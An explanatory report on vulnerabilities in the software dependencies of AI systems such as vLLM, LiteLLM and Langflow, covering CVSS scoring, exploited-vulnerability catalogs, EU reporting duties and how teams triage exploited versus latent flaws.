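# Vulnerabilities in the dependencies of AI systems: telling exploited flaws from latent ones in production and staging

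## What do AI systems depend on, and what does it mean for a flaw to be exploited?

A company that offers an AI system writes only a small part of the code the system runs. Other people wrote the mathematical libraries and the server that answers requests, and very often they trained the model too. Each of these is a dependency, meaning software, a model file or a service that others make and that a team needs to build or run its system. Public databases list far more flaws in dependencies than any team can repair at once, so teams have to decide which to repair first. This decision, called vulnerability triage, depends largely on whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether they could use it against the team's own system.

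### The layers of dependency

Numerical and model libraries are at the bottom of the stack. PyTorch does the matrix arithmetic for training and running models, and Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, supplies ready-made model designs that run on top of it. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a paper on keeping users' data separate on a shared model server, surveys PyTorch, Transformers, ONNX, TensorFlow and Triton Server, and finds that they typically have large codebases and exploitable vulnerabilities.

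An inference server, such as the widely used vLLM, loads a trained model and answers requests for it over a network. An organization may put a gateway such as LiteLLM in front of the server, or in front of several commercial models, to give its programs a single address for many model providers. The gateway has to log in to each provider on its users' behalf, so it usually stores the providers' API keys, the secret strings that identify a paying customer. Agent builders such as Langflow belong to the same layer. They let a user assemble model calls and other tools into a workflow on a web page, and some of the steps can run code. If the operator doesn't require a login for such a tool, a stranger can run any code on the host. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes this risk as mundane in mechanism and severe in consequence.

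Teams download pretrained models, such as the open Qwen models, as files, much as they do software, and often from Hugging Face's public site. Some file formats can carry program code as well as the model's numbers. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies of eight countries, describes attackers who add code to a packaged model so that it runs when a user loads the file. The guidance also counts training data, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain.

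The last layer consists of the registries and build tools that deliver everything else. PyPI is the public registry for Python packages. Docker, a common build tool, packs a program and its dependencies into an image, a bundle that any server can start. An attacker who gets into this layer doesn't need an accidental flaw, because a malicious package already contains the attacker's code.

A direct dependency is one that a team chose, and a transitive dependency is one that the team's choices need in turn. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that each package installation brings in transitive dependencies and widens the area open to attack. A team that installs vLLM, for example, also gets the image-processing library OpenCV and with it FFmpeg's video decoders, though probably few people who run a language model think of a video decoder as part of their system.

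Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 482 different Python packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library. About 60% of the packages appeared only once, while torch (PyTorch's package name) and a few others were in more than three quarters of the repositories. A flaw in torch could therefore affect most of these projects. The rarely used packages are harder to monitor because some are maintained much better than others. The count leaves out much of what a working installation contains, because Liu and colleagues read the import statements in each repository's own code, where most transitive dependencies do not appear.

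### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

A CVE, such as CVE-2026-22778, is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalog holds one record per vulnerability, and partner organizations around the world assign and publish the records. Library maintainers, scanning tools and security teams can use the identifier to refer to the same flaw. The identifier exists only after somebody has found and disclosed the flaw, which can take years. In the packages that Liu and colleagues studied, half of the vulnerabilities stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general.

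CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, shows how a transitive dependency can matter. An attacker first sends an invalid image. The imaging library raises an error, and vulnerable versions of vLLM return the error text to the sender with a memory address in it. Operating systems randomize where programs sit in memory so that attackers cannot guess addresses, but NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* reports that the leaked address cuts the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video. A decoder in OpenCV and FFmpeg writes past the end of its allotted memory, which lets the attacker run commands on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the vLLM flaw depends on this decoder flaw, which has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM requires no login by default, and that the attack works through one of its routes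 even when the operator has set an API key.

This flaw has a CVSS base score of 9.8 out of 10. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns a few judgments about a flaw into a number. In version 3.1 there are eight. Four concern the difficulty of an attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last is whether the damage crosses into components under someone else's authority. The vLLM flaw gets the worst value on the first seven and "unchanged" on the last, and the arithmetic runs as follows:

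- Combined loss: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, where 0.56 is the weight of a "high" loss
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, with one weight for each of the four judgments about difficulty
- Base score: 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8

The CVSS base score doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever attacked the flaw, or on how a particular company has set up its server. "Exploitability" here means only how easy an attack would be under the conditions that the flaw requires. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, states in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk, and tells users not to rely on it alone. Version 4.0 also has metrics for threat and for the user's own environment. A score labelled CVSS-B uses the base metrics alone, and a T or an E is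 added to the label when the threat or environmental metrics are included.

Most people nonetheless see the base score with a severity label. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores of 9.0 or above critical. Even the base score can vary depending on who computes it, as Red Hat warns its customers, because an open-source component's severity may depend on how a vendor builds it into a product.

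Some CVEs have no score from NVD. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analyzed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, they have added details only to CVEs they prioritize, and they no longer routinely compute a separate severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Teams may therefore wait a long time for NVD to analyze a flaw in an obscure AI library.

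### Production, staging and development

Production means the systems that serve real users or hold live data. Staging is a copy of production where a team tests a release before it goes live. The development environment is where people make the software and the models. It includes laptops, notebooks (web pages for writing and running code piece by piece), training clusters and automated build systems. The Center for Internet Security's *Separate Production and Non-Production Systems* groups staging, development and integration testing as non-production, and counts how many production systems have at least one non-production counterpart.

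Development and production are harder to separate in AI work than in ordinary software, where a test machine can run on made-up records. Training a model takes a lot of real data, and NCSC New Zealand points out that organizations often keep this data in one place so that training can retrieve it efficiently. By the definitions above, a training cluster full of customer records is both a development environment and a production environment. A notebook often holds a cloud key because the researcher needs one to read the data. The services that record experiments also hold data and credentials, according to *Securing the AI Agent*, and much of the software around models runs outside hardened production environments.

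NIST's control *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data* requires organizations to protect a preproduction environment at the same level as any live data in it, regardless of how the machine is labeled.

A system is publicly exposed if untrusted parties can reach it over a public network, whatever its stage of release, so an experiment on a cloud machine can be as exposed as the company's main product. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) attributes much of the exposure of AI services to software whose developers assume that the operator will provide a trusted network. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but the documented setup for several users opens it to every network the machine is on. Ray, which distributes computation over a cluster, has a dashboard that requires no login by design. The paper cites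 a measurement of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services in which missing authentication and missing encryption were widespread.

### Four states of a flaw

"We have a critical vulnerability" can describe four quite different situations.

| State | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| The flawed component is present | An inventory shows a vulnerable version on the machine |
| The flaw can be exploited here | The machine's settings and network let an attacker's input get to the vulnerable code |
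| Someone has exploited it somewhere | Reliable evidence of an attack on any system |
| Someone has exploited it here | Traces of an attack on this machine |

Presence is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Establishing it requires an inventory, and the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends one that covers datasets, model files and prompts as well as software. Liu and colleagues found that 75.8% of the repositories with a dependency file listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. That is less alarming than it sounds, because in packages with any reported vulnerability, a median of 87.5% of versions are vulnerable. The 75.8% figure comes from configuration files and does not measure how many of those flaws an attacker could use.

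The vLLM flaw shows the difference between the first two states. Every version from 0.8.3 up to, but excluding, 0.14.1 contains it, and a scanner will flag all of them at 9.8, but according to GitLab, deployments that do not serve a video model are unaffected. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a second vLLM flaw, in which versions before 0.22.0 relied on an "assert" statement for a security check while loading part of a model. Python skips such statements in optimized mode, which is the only mode where an attacker who publishes a malicious model on Hugging Face can run code on a server that loads it. Two companies with identical software can therefore be in different states if only one of them runs Python in optimized mode.

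An attacker could have exploited the flaw at a company that served a video model on a vulnerable version, open to the internet, in February 2026. But the security vendor PointGuard AI, in *vLLM Serving Framework Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution*, recorded no confirmed attacks anywhere at the time of disclosure. The flaw was latent, which means that it was known but nobody had reliable evidence of exploitation. Attacks may still have happened without anyone noticing or reporting them.

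Conversely, a flaw that attackers have exploited elsewhere may not be exploitable in a particular company's installation. The LiteLLM gateway had a SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in how it checked the API key on an incoming request. A stranger could send a specially written key that became part of a database command. Attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure and went straight for API keys and provider credentials, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. It is therefore an exploited vulnerability, the kind that belongs in the KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of such flaws. But one line in the gateway's settings, which turns off certain error logs, removes the path by which a stranger's input reaches the vulnerable query, so attackers could not exploit the flaw at a company that already had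 that line in place.

Patching a flaw does not show whether anyone has already exploited it in a particular deployment. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, told users to upgrade, and separately told anyone whose gateway had been open to an untrusted network to search the database's query history for signs of the attack. An intruder who copied the provider keys before the upgrade still has them afterward. If a flaw has been exploited in a particular deployment, it was exploitable there at the time. It has also therefore been exploited somewhere, though the victim may be the only one in a position to know.

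### An example company

Pellworth is an invented company that sells law firms an assistant for reading contracts. It has four systems that matter for triage:

- **The gateway.** A LiteLLM server on the public internet takes customers' requests and passes them to a vLLM server behind it and to two commercial providers. Its database holds the providers' API keys. The vLLM server runs a text model only.
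- **The staging copy.** This runs the same images as production, on a private network that only staff can enter.
- **The notebook server.** Pellworth's researchers use it, from inside the company, to try out new models. It holds a cloud key that opens the store of training data.
- **The build system.** It downloads packages from PyPI, assembles them into images and publishes the images, which production and staging then fetch. It holds the credential that allows it to publish.

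Suppose Pellworth is running LiteLLM 1.83.5 without the protective setting on both the gateway and the staging copy when news of CVE-2026-42208 comes out. Dholakia and Jaffer list versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 as affected, so both machines have the flawed component. Attackers have exploited the flaw somewhere. Anyone on the internet can try it on the gateway, but an attacker would have to get into the private network before trying it on the staging copy. Pellworth's engineers can install version 1.83.7 on both machines that afternoon, but they will not know whether the provider keys are still secret until someone has searched the gateway's query history.

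## What counts as evidence that a vulnerability is being exploited?

A team can check its own inventory to see whether it runs a flawed component. It learns about attacks on other people's systems mostly from published lists of exploited vulnerabilities. These lists differ in length and in how quickly they add new entries, partly because their publishers accept different things as evidence.

### How a CVE enters the KEV catalog

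CISA began the KEV catalog in November 2021 to tell US federal civilian agencies which flaws they had to fix, and many companies and foreign governments now use it too. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for a listing:

- The flaw has a CVE identifier.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it "in the wild", meaning in a real attack.
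- There is a clear remedy. This is usually an update from the vendor, but for a product that no longer gets updates it can mean taking the product off the network.

CISA (2026) repeated the same three conditions in an alert issued on June 11. The agency defines exploitation as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, whether or not the attack succeeds.

| Event | Does CISA count it as exploitation? |
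|---|---|
| A successful attack on a real system | Yes |
| An attack that fails because the target is not vulnerable | Yes, as an attempt |
| Malicious code that runs on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to record attacks | Yes, as an attempt, because the attacker gets no real information |
| Scanning | No |
| Security research on an exploit | No |
| Published proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack would work | No |

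CISA acknowledges that published attack code can make an attack more likely, but its publication doesn't show that anyone has used it. CISA also doesn't consider how easy a flaw is to exploit when deciding whether to list it. It can list a flaw on the basis of failed attempts alone, so attackers may never have got in through a listed flaw. A listing doesn't mean that attacks are still going on, because CISA uses "exploited" and "under active exploitation" as synonyms.

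In *KEVology*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, writes that a flaw must also matter to US federal civilian interests, which include critical infrastructure and some systems of allied governments. As an example of the remedy condition, Beardsley says CISA had not listed the Windows flaw known as BlackLotus because the only mitigation took effort and expertise, and the agency could not realistically tell its users to stop running Windows.

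The evidence comes mostly from security vendors, incident responders and infrastructure operators, and occasionally from confidential government reporting. SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations* reports that CISA adds flaws to its catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence, and also buys threat data, including honeypot detections. Outsiders can't always verify the listings. SecurityWeek found no public account of an attack for some listed flaws, though CISA confirmed to the magazine that attackers had exploited all of them.

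### Other lists and what they record

VulnCheck, a security company, publishes a free list with a lower threshold. It adds a flaw on any confirmed evidence of exploitation, and doesn't require a remedy or any connection to the US government. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. Some of the evidence comes from its "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it puts on the internet as decoys. VulnCheck has also identified 28 exploited flaws in AI systems, and its canaries have recorded attacks on ten of them.

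The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, maintains the European vulnerability database, which also marks exploited flaws. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examined 1,632 of its exploited-vulnerability records in July 2026 and found that all but four came from CISA. Ruohonen (2026), in *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, had earlier compared the exploited flaws in the database with 1,291 flaws whose disclosure ENISA or national response teams had coordinated. No flaw was in both groups, which suggests that the European bodies had done little to assess exploitation themselves. A team that finds a flaw in both CISA's KEV catalog and the European database should usually count that as one piece of evidence.

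GCVE is an initiative that lets organizations publish vulnerability records without a central authority. It keeps a directory of exploited-vulnerability lists and does not rule on which is right, so several organizations can make separate claims about the same flaw (GCVE, 2026). Its *Known Exploited Vulnerability (KEV) Assertion Format* has fields for who claims exploitation, when, on what basis and with what confidence. GCVE calls a single observed attack a sighting. A sighting can support such a claim, but GCVE doesn't treat it as a listing by itself.

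GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the record for a flaw in the agent builder Langflow, shows the format:

| Field | CISA's entry | Previdian's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence type | Vendor report | Public report |
| Signal | Successful exploitation | Successful exploitation |
| Confidence | 80% | 70% |
| First seen | March 25, 2026 | June 1, 2026 |

Previdian runs the largest list in the directory. The two confidence figures are probably fixed settings for each source rather than judgments about Langflow. In GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a comparison of five lists on September 26, 2026, all 1,726 CISA entries have the type "vendor report" and an average confidence of 0.8, while all 2,803 Previdian entries have the type "public report" and an average of 0.7. The "first seen" dates are also less informative than their name suggests, because each is the day the organization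 added the flaw to its list.

The evidence type is more useful where it separates first-hand observation from reports. The Shadowserver Foundation, for example, bases all 1,307 of its entries on its own honeypots. Of the 3,135 flaws across the five lists, 32% have both kinds of evidence, 10% have only observation and 58% have only reports.

### How much the lists differ in coverage and speed

CISA's catalog contains 55% of those 3,135 flaws, but its share is much smaller in other comparisons. Of the 61 newly exploited flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's decoys in the first half of 2026, CISA had listed 12, or 20%, when Garrity wrote. Cyentia's older *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, from when the catalog held about 1,000 flaws, puts the gap in the catalog's coverage at roughly 94%.

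These figures differ so much because the analysts compared the catalog with different sources. The lists in GCVE's directory are partly copied from one another, which raises CISA's share. VulnCheck's decoys recorded recent attacks, and CISA may later list some of the flaws used in them. VulnCheck also sells exploitation data, so it has a commercial interest in a large gap. But even in the comparison most favorable to CISA, the catalog omits nearly half of the known exploited flaws.

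Embry's *What 28 Days of Faster Vulnerability Intelligence Is Worth* compares when VulnCheck and CISA listed 376 flaws that appear on both their lists. VulnCheck was ahead by 28 days on average, but the median was only 3 days, because a few very long delays, one of them 567 days, pull up the average. VulnCheck was first for 254 flaws and tied with CISA on the other 122. Yet Garrity, writing about a later period, credits CISA as the first source for 19 flaws on VulnCheck's list. VulnCheck probably adds CISA's new entries on the same day, in which case Embry's comparison could never have shown CISA ahead. The comparison also leaves out every flaw that only one of the two had listed.

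Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* measured from the day of disclosure instead. The median time to listing was 10 days in CISA's catalog and 5 in Tenable's own database, while the averages were 50 and 42 days. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) warns against such averages because they mix new flaws with very old ones. CISA listed the flaw behind the Conficker worm in May 2026, more than 17 years after its publication. For new flaws, a few days can still matter. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat reports from social media. It picked up eight exploited flaws between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA listed them, including the Langflow flaw, which it found 1.9 days before.

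Even the delay between lists is hard to measure. In GCVE's comparison, half of the flaws on more than one list reached all of their lists within one day. In another copy of the same comparison, CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, the figure was 18 days.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the earliest dated evidence of exploitation for 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 dates came from first-hand detection by a honeypot or similar sensor. More than a thousand dates fell on days when someone had launched a catalog or imported a backlog in bulk. At best, a listing date shows that exploitation had begun by then. Published figures for "time to exploitation" therefore often measure how quickly catalog maintainers list flaws, much more than how quickly attackers exploit them.

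### The European definitions and the duty to report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), distinguishes exploitable vulnerabilities from actively exploited ones. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operational conditions. It counts as actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission.

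The second definition is close to CISA's wording, but the two may differ on failed attacks. The glossary entry *Actively exploited vulnerability* describes an attacker who uses the flaw to breach the security of users or other people. An attempt against a honeypot would not be enough on that reading, although CISA accepts it. Good-faith security testing doesn't count under either definition. Ruohonen notes that the Act mostly doesn't specify how to determine active exploitation or whether it must reach some level of seriousness.

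Manufacturers have to make that decision quickly. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in a product they sell in the EU. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
- A full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- A final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available

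According to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the reports go to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) through a single online platform, which was live by September 14. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the duty is in force, although the Act's technical requirements for products don't apply until December 2027. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that open-source stewards, organizations that support an open-source project over the long term, must also report to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

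The duty covers any such flaw in the product, including one in a library that somebody else wrote, but it depends on what the manufacturer knows. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but that a customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadline, even for a product they no longer support. The manufacturer may have nothing to report if a victim tells nobody.

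Reporting an exploited flaw to the authorities also does not list it publicly. Under a 2026 regulation reproduced by Springlex (2026), the CSIRT that receives a report may sometimes delay sharing it even with CSIRTs in other countries, for instance when a mitigation should be ready within 72 hours. Reports may still affect what the public sees, since ENISA publishes a small list of exploited flaws that European CSIRTs have observed, separate from the entries it takes from CISA. The list had 56 entries in GCVE's September comparison and 82 in the data that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used in early November, though the growth may have causes other than reporting.

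### What a missing listing shows

Suppose a flaw is on none of the lists a team reads. How much should that reassure the team? A short calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that attackers have exploited the flaw, before anyone checks a list, and let *c* be the share of exploited flaws that the list covers. If the list has no false entries, then

P(exploited, given no listing) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

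Garrity reports that the number of flaws VulnCheck adds in a half-year has ranged from 1.4% to 2.7% of the number of new CVEs since late 2023, so 2% is a reasonable starting value for an average flaw. The three estimates of CISA's coverage then give these results:

| CISA's coverage measured against | Coverage | Probability of exploitation for an unlisted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five lists combined | 55% | 0.9% |
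| Attacks on decoys, first half of 2026 | 20% | 1.6% |
| The older, broader study | 6% | 1.9% |

Attackers have probably not exploited a typical unlisted flaw, mainly because they exploit few flaws at all. If a list includes 20% of exploited flaws, a flaw's absence from it lowers the estimated probability of exploitation only from 2% to 1.6%. For a flaw in a gateway on the public internet, with attack code in circulation, the estimate might start at 40% and fall to about 35%. Absence lowers the estimate even less just after disclosure, when the list's maintainers have had no time to add the flaw.

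The calculation also wrongly assumes that all exploited flaws are equally likely to get onto a list. Observers see the most exploitation where they have sensors. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress sites, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of Garrity's 495 flaws, and a third of the 495 were in content management systems such as WordPress. Attackers may well prefer these products, but defenders also watch them closely.

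Honeypots have a similar bias towards products that face the internet. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note, a honeypot records only attempts against itself, and only from the day it starts recording. A honeypot that waits for incoming connections would miss an attack through the vLLM flaw in which the victim downloads a malicious model, because nobody connects to the victim. It would also miss an attack on Pellworth's notebook server by someone already inside the company network.

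Other attacks involve no CVE. VulnCheck had to publish CVEs itself for 34 of the 495 flaws, and CISA could not have listed those flaws until they had CVEs. About 23% of the 495 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVEs were published. An intruder who finds an agent builder open to the internet without a login may not need a flaw.

Finally, many victims don't publish what happened to them, and some never notice. A company that finds signs of theft in its LiteLLM query history may change its keys and tell no one. Beardsley writes that some vendors also share little because they fear for their reputation.

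### Why a strict list is still useful

CISA still has reason not to list flaws on weaker evidence. A listing sets off work at more than 100 federal agencies, and Beardsley calls each entry a "million-dollar bug". A mistaken entry would waste that money and make agencies less willing to act on the next one. Cyentia found that a flaw in the catalog is almost certainly a real threat, and that a typical organization can fix about ten times as many flaws as keeping up with the catalog requires. Adding more doubtful entries would make the catalog less reliable and harder to keep up with.

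Bonhomme and Dulaunoy at first overcounted exploited flaws because a collection program had recorded each exploit published in Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, as an observed attack. Exploit-DB supplied 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. After they corrected the error, the number of exploited flaws fell from 5,620 to 3,574, and the number that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. CISA's rule against counting proof-of-concept code prevents this mistake.

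Some listed flaws are more urgent than others, even when the evidence of exploitation is trustworthy. Beardsley counted 1,488 entries in January 2026 and found that only 483 (32%) let an attacker take over a system across a network without a login or any action by a user. Many of the others are useful only to an attacker who already has some access or can trick someone into opening a file.

The argument for a strict list is good, but such a list supports conclusions only about the flaws on it. Suppose a researcher at Pellworth has installed Langflow on the notebook server. VulnCheck had seen attackers use two Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, to get into its decoys and collect credentials, but CISA had added neither to its KEV catalog when Garrity wrote. If Pellworth checked only the catalog at that point, it would record both flaws as latent.

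## Which AI libraries and platforms have been attacked in real deployments?

Langflow, an agent builder, has more flaws publicly known to have been exploited than any other AI product. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity list twelve in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, and evidence that eleven of them were exploited appeared only in 2026. Most other known attacks were on gateways and workflow tools. Much of the evidence comes from decoy systems, which show what attackers try better than they show how many companies attackers have broken into.

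### The Langflow flaws

Four of the twelve show how much the timing can vary. Each of them can let an outsider run code on the server.

| Flaw | The mistake | Made public | First known attack | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A function that runs code didn't require a login | April 2025 | By April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A function for public workflows ran code from any caller | March 17, 2026 | March 18, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
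| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow trusted requests from any website | December 2025 | By January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | A default setting gave any caller administrator rights | July 17, 2026 | By August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |

"By" marks the day VulnCheck listed the flaw, so the first attack may have come earlier.

Langflow's maintainers fixed CVE-2025-3248 in version 1.3.0, but attackers still exploit the flaw. In April 2026, a year after it became public, an attacker used it to break into a VulnCheck decoy.

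CVE-2026-33017 is a similar flaw in a different function. Langflow lets users publish a workflow for anyone to run, so this function doesn't require a login. But it also accepted a caller's own version of the workflow, including any code inside it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the first two days of attacks. The security company set up vulnerable Langflow servers with several cloud providers within hours of the advisory, and recorded the first attempt about 20 hours after the advisory's publication. Nobody had yet published attack code on GitHub, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable function and explained the flaw.

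The attacks came from six internet addresses, but there may have been only two attackers. Four addresses sent an identical test, which ran a harmless command and reported the result, and Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind them. The other two sent stolen data to the same server. The 20-hour figure is the time from the advisory to the first test of the flaw. The first theft of secrets came almost 25 hours after the advisory, when an attacker copied the server's environment variables, the settings in which Langflow installations usually keep API keys and database passwords.

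According to the security company Expel, CVE-2025-34291 let a malicious web page act in Langflow on a logged-in user's behalf once the user opened it in another tab. Decoys are probably poor at recording this kind of attack, because an unattended decoy has no user to open the page. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned on May 29 that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw, and The Stack reports that they had used it to breach Langflow installations. Langflow had released a fix in December.

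INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) attributes the newest of the four flaws to the combination of two functions, one that gives administrator rights to anyone who can connect and another that runs code a user submits. Default installations of versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0 are vulnerable. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms that CISA listed the flaw on evidence of active exploitation. The listing came 18 days after the flaw was published.

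CISA had listed only six of the twelve Langflow flaws when Reiter and colleagues wrote in August. It listed those six between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck did. The other six include CVE-2026-5027, which Tenable reported to Langflow's maintainers in January and attackers were using by May. A thirteenth flaw, CVE-2026-0768, became public in January 2026, before there was a fix. SecurityWeek later reported more than 360 attempts to exploit it on VulnCheck's decoys in the UK, with attackers looking for secret keys and SSH access.

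### LiteLLM, Kestra and LMDeploy

CISA listed three flaws in the LiteLLM gateway in 2026. The first was CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw that attackers used to steal provider keys. Paganini (2026) reported that listing on May 11 in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*.

CISA added CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on June 8, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its function for testing these connections starts any program the user names. The function requires a login, but attackers can bypass that requirement by combining this flaw with one in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses.

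The third flaw, CVE-2026-59822, is in the login check for MCP. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that when the gateway failed to validate a caller's token, it treated the caller as a user with no restrictions, so any made-up token worked. Wiz's researchers found the flaw earlier in the year and later saw attackers try it on their decoys.

This third flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affects every version before 1.84.0. When Pellworth's engineers installed version 1.83.7 to fix the SQL injection flaw, they also fixed CVE-2026-42271, but their gateway still contains the third flaw.

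CVE-2026-59822 was one of seven flaws that CISA added on September 2. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the full list:

- LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822
- Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows, CVE-2026-49869
- Starlette, CVE-2026-48710
- JFrog Artifactory, which stores software packages, CVE-2026-82329
- Sangoma Switchvox, a telephone system, CVE-2026-9586
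- SonicWall's SMA1000 remote-access appliances, CVE-2026-83548 and CVE-2026-83549

CISA has not attributed the seven to a single group or campaign. According to the security company Brandefense, CISA's catalog now also includes CVE-2026-102895, a login bypass in GPUStack, which manages clusters of graphics processors. LiteLLM's users have also faced malicious releases of the package itself, a separate problem from these flaws.

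Attackers reportedly tried to exploit a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for serving language models, within 13 hours of the flaw's disclosure. Garrity lists LMDeploy's maker, InternLM, among AI products and projects with newly known exploitation in the first half of 2026, though CISA's September additions did not include the flaw.

Such fast attacks are a minority. About 38% of the flaws that VulnCheck added in that half-year had evidence of exploitation within a month of their CVEs' publication, and 30% had none until more than a year after publication. So a team that has left a Langflow flaw unpatched for a year without trouble can't assume attackers have lost interest in it.

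### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

On August 26, Microsoft (2026) published findings about three AI systems that attackers had broken into. It doesn't name the victims, but it describes what the attackers did in more detail than a catalog entry would.

The first was a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through the gateway's internet-facing interface, and the evidence is consistent with CVE-2026-42271 combined with the Starlette flaw. The attackers copied the provider keys, the gateway's master key and the database login from the running program. They then used that login to copy more keys from the database, including those the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed scheduled tasks belonging to rival miners, and added an SSH key that would let them return.

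The second was a RAGFlow server, which finds passages in a company's documents so that a model can answer questions about them. The attackers altered the application to send them any provider key users entered from then on. The change could survive a restart. Microsoft found no miner, so the attackers seem to have wanted only the keys.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers entered through RAGFlow's exposed interface, but low confidence about which vulnerability they used, if any. Several published CVEs could fit, and the server's monitoring data was not enough to tell them apart. Exploited flaws can also stay off the lists in this way, because investigators may find a victim and still not know which CVE to report.

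The third was a Kestra server. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers used CVE-2026-49869 to get past the login and create a workflow that ran their own commands. They searched the settings of other containers on the same machine for secrets and installed a miner. CISA listed the flaw a week after Microsoft's report.

Attackers other than key thieves and miners also seem to be interested in AI software. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* lists a Langflow flaw among the ten vulnerabilities used most that quarter by advanced persistent threat (APT) groups, which are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over a long period. Kaspersky calls the Langflow attack one of the first cases of such a group exploiting AI technology. Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws.

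### What decoys have recorded

Other security companies besides VulnCheck and Sysdig run decoys of AI systems. Wiz watched decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other services for 90 days. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a worldwide network of AI decoys, and Techzine reports on a campaign that Pillar Security recorded on its own decoys.

| Operator | Period | What it recorded |
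|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 2026 | More than 15,000 successful attempts through three Langflow flaws |
| Wiz | 90 days | Methods of attack, without totals |
| Zenity | Not stated | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts |
| Pillar Security | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day |

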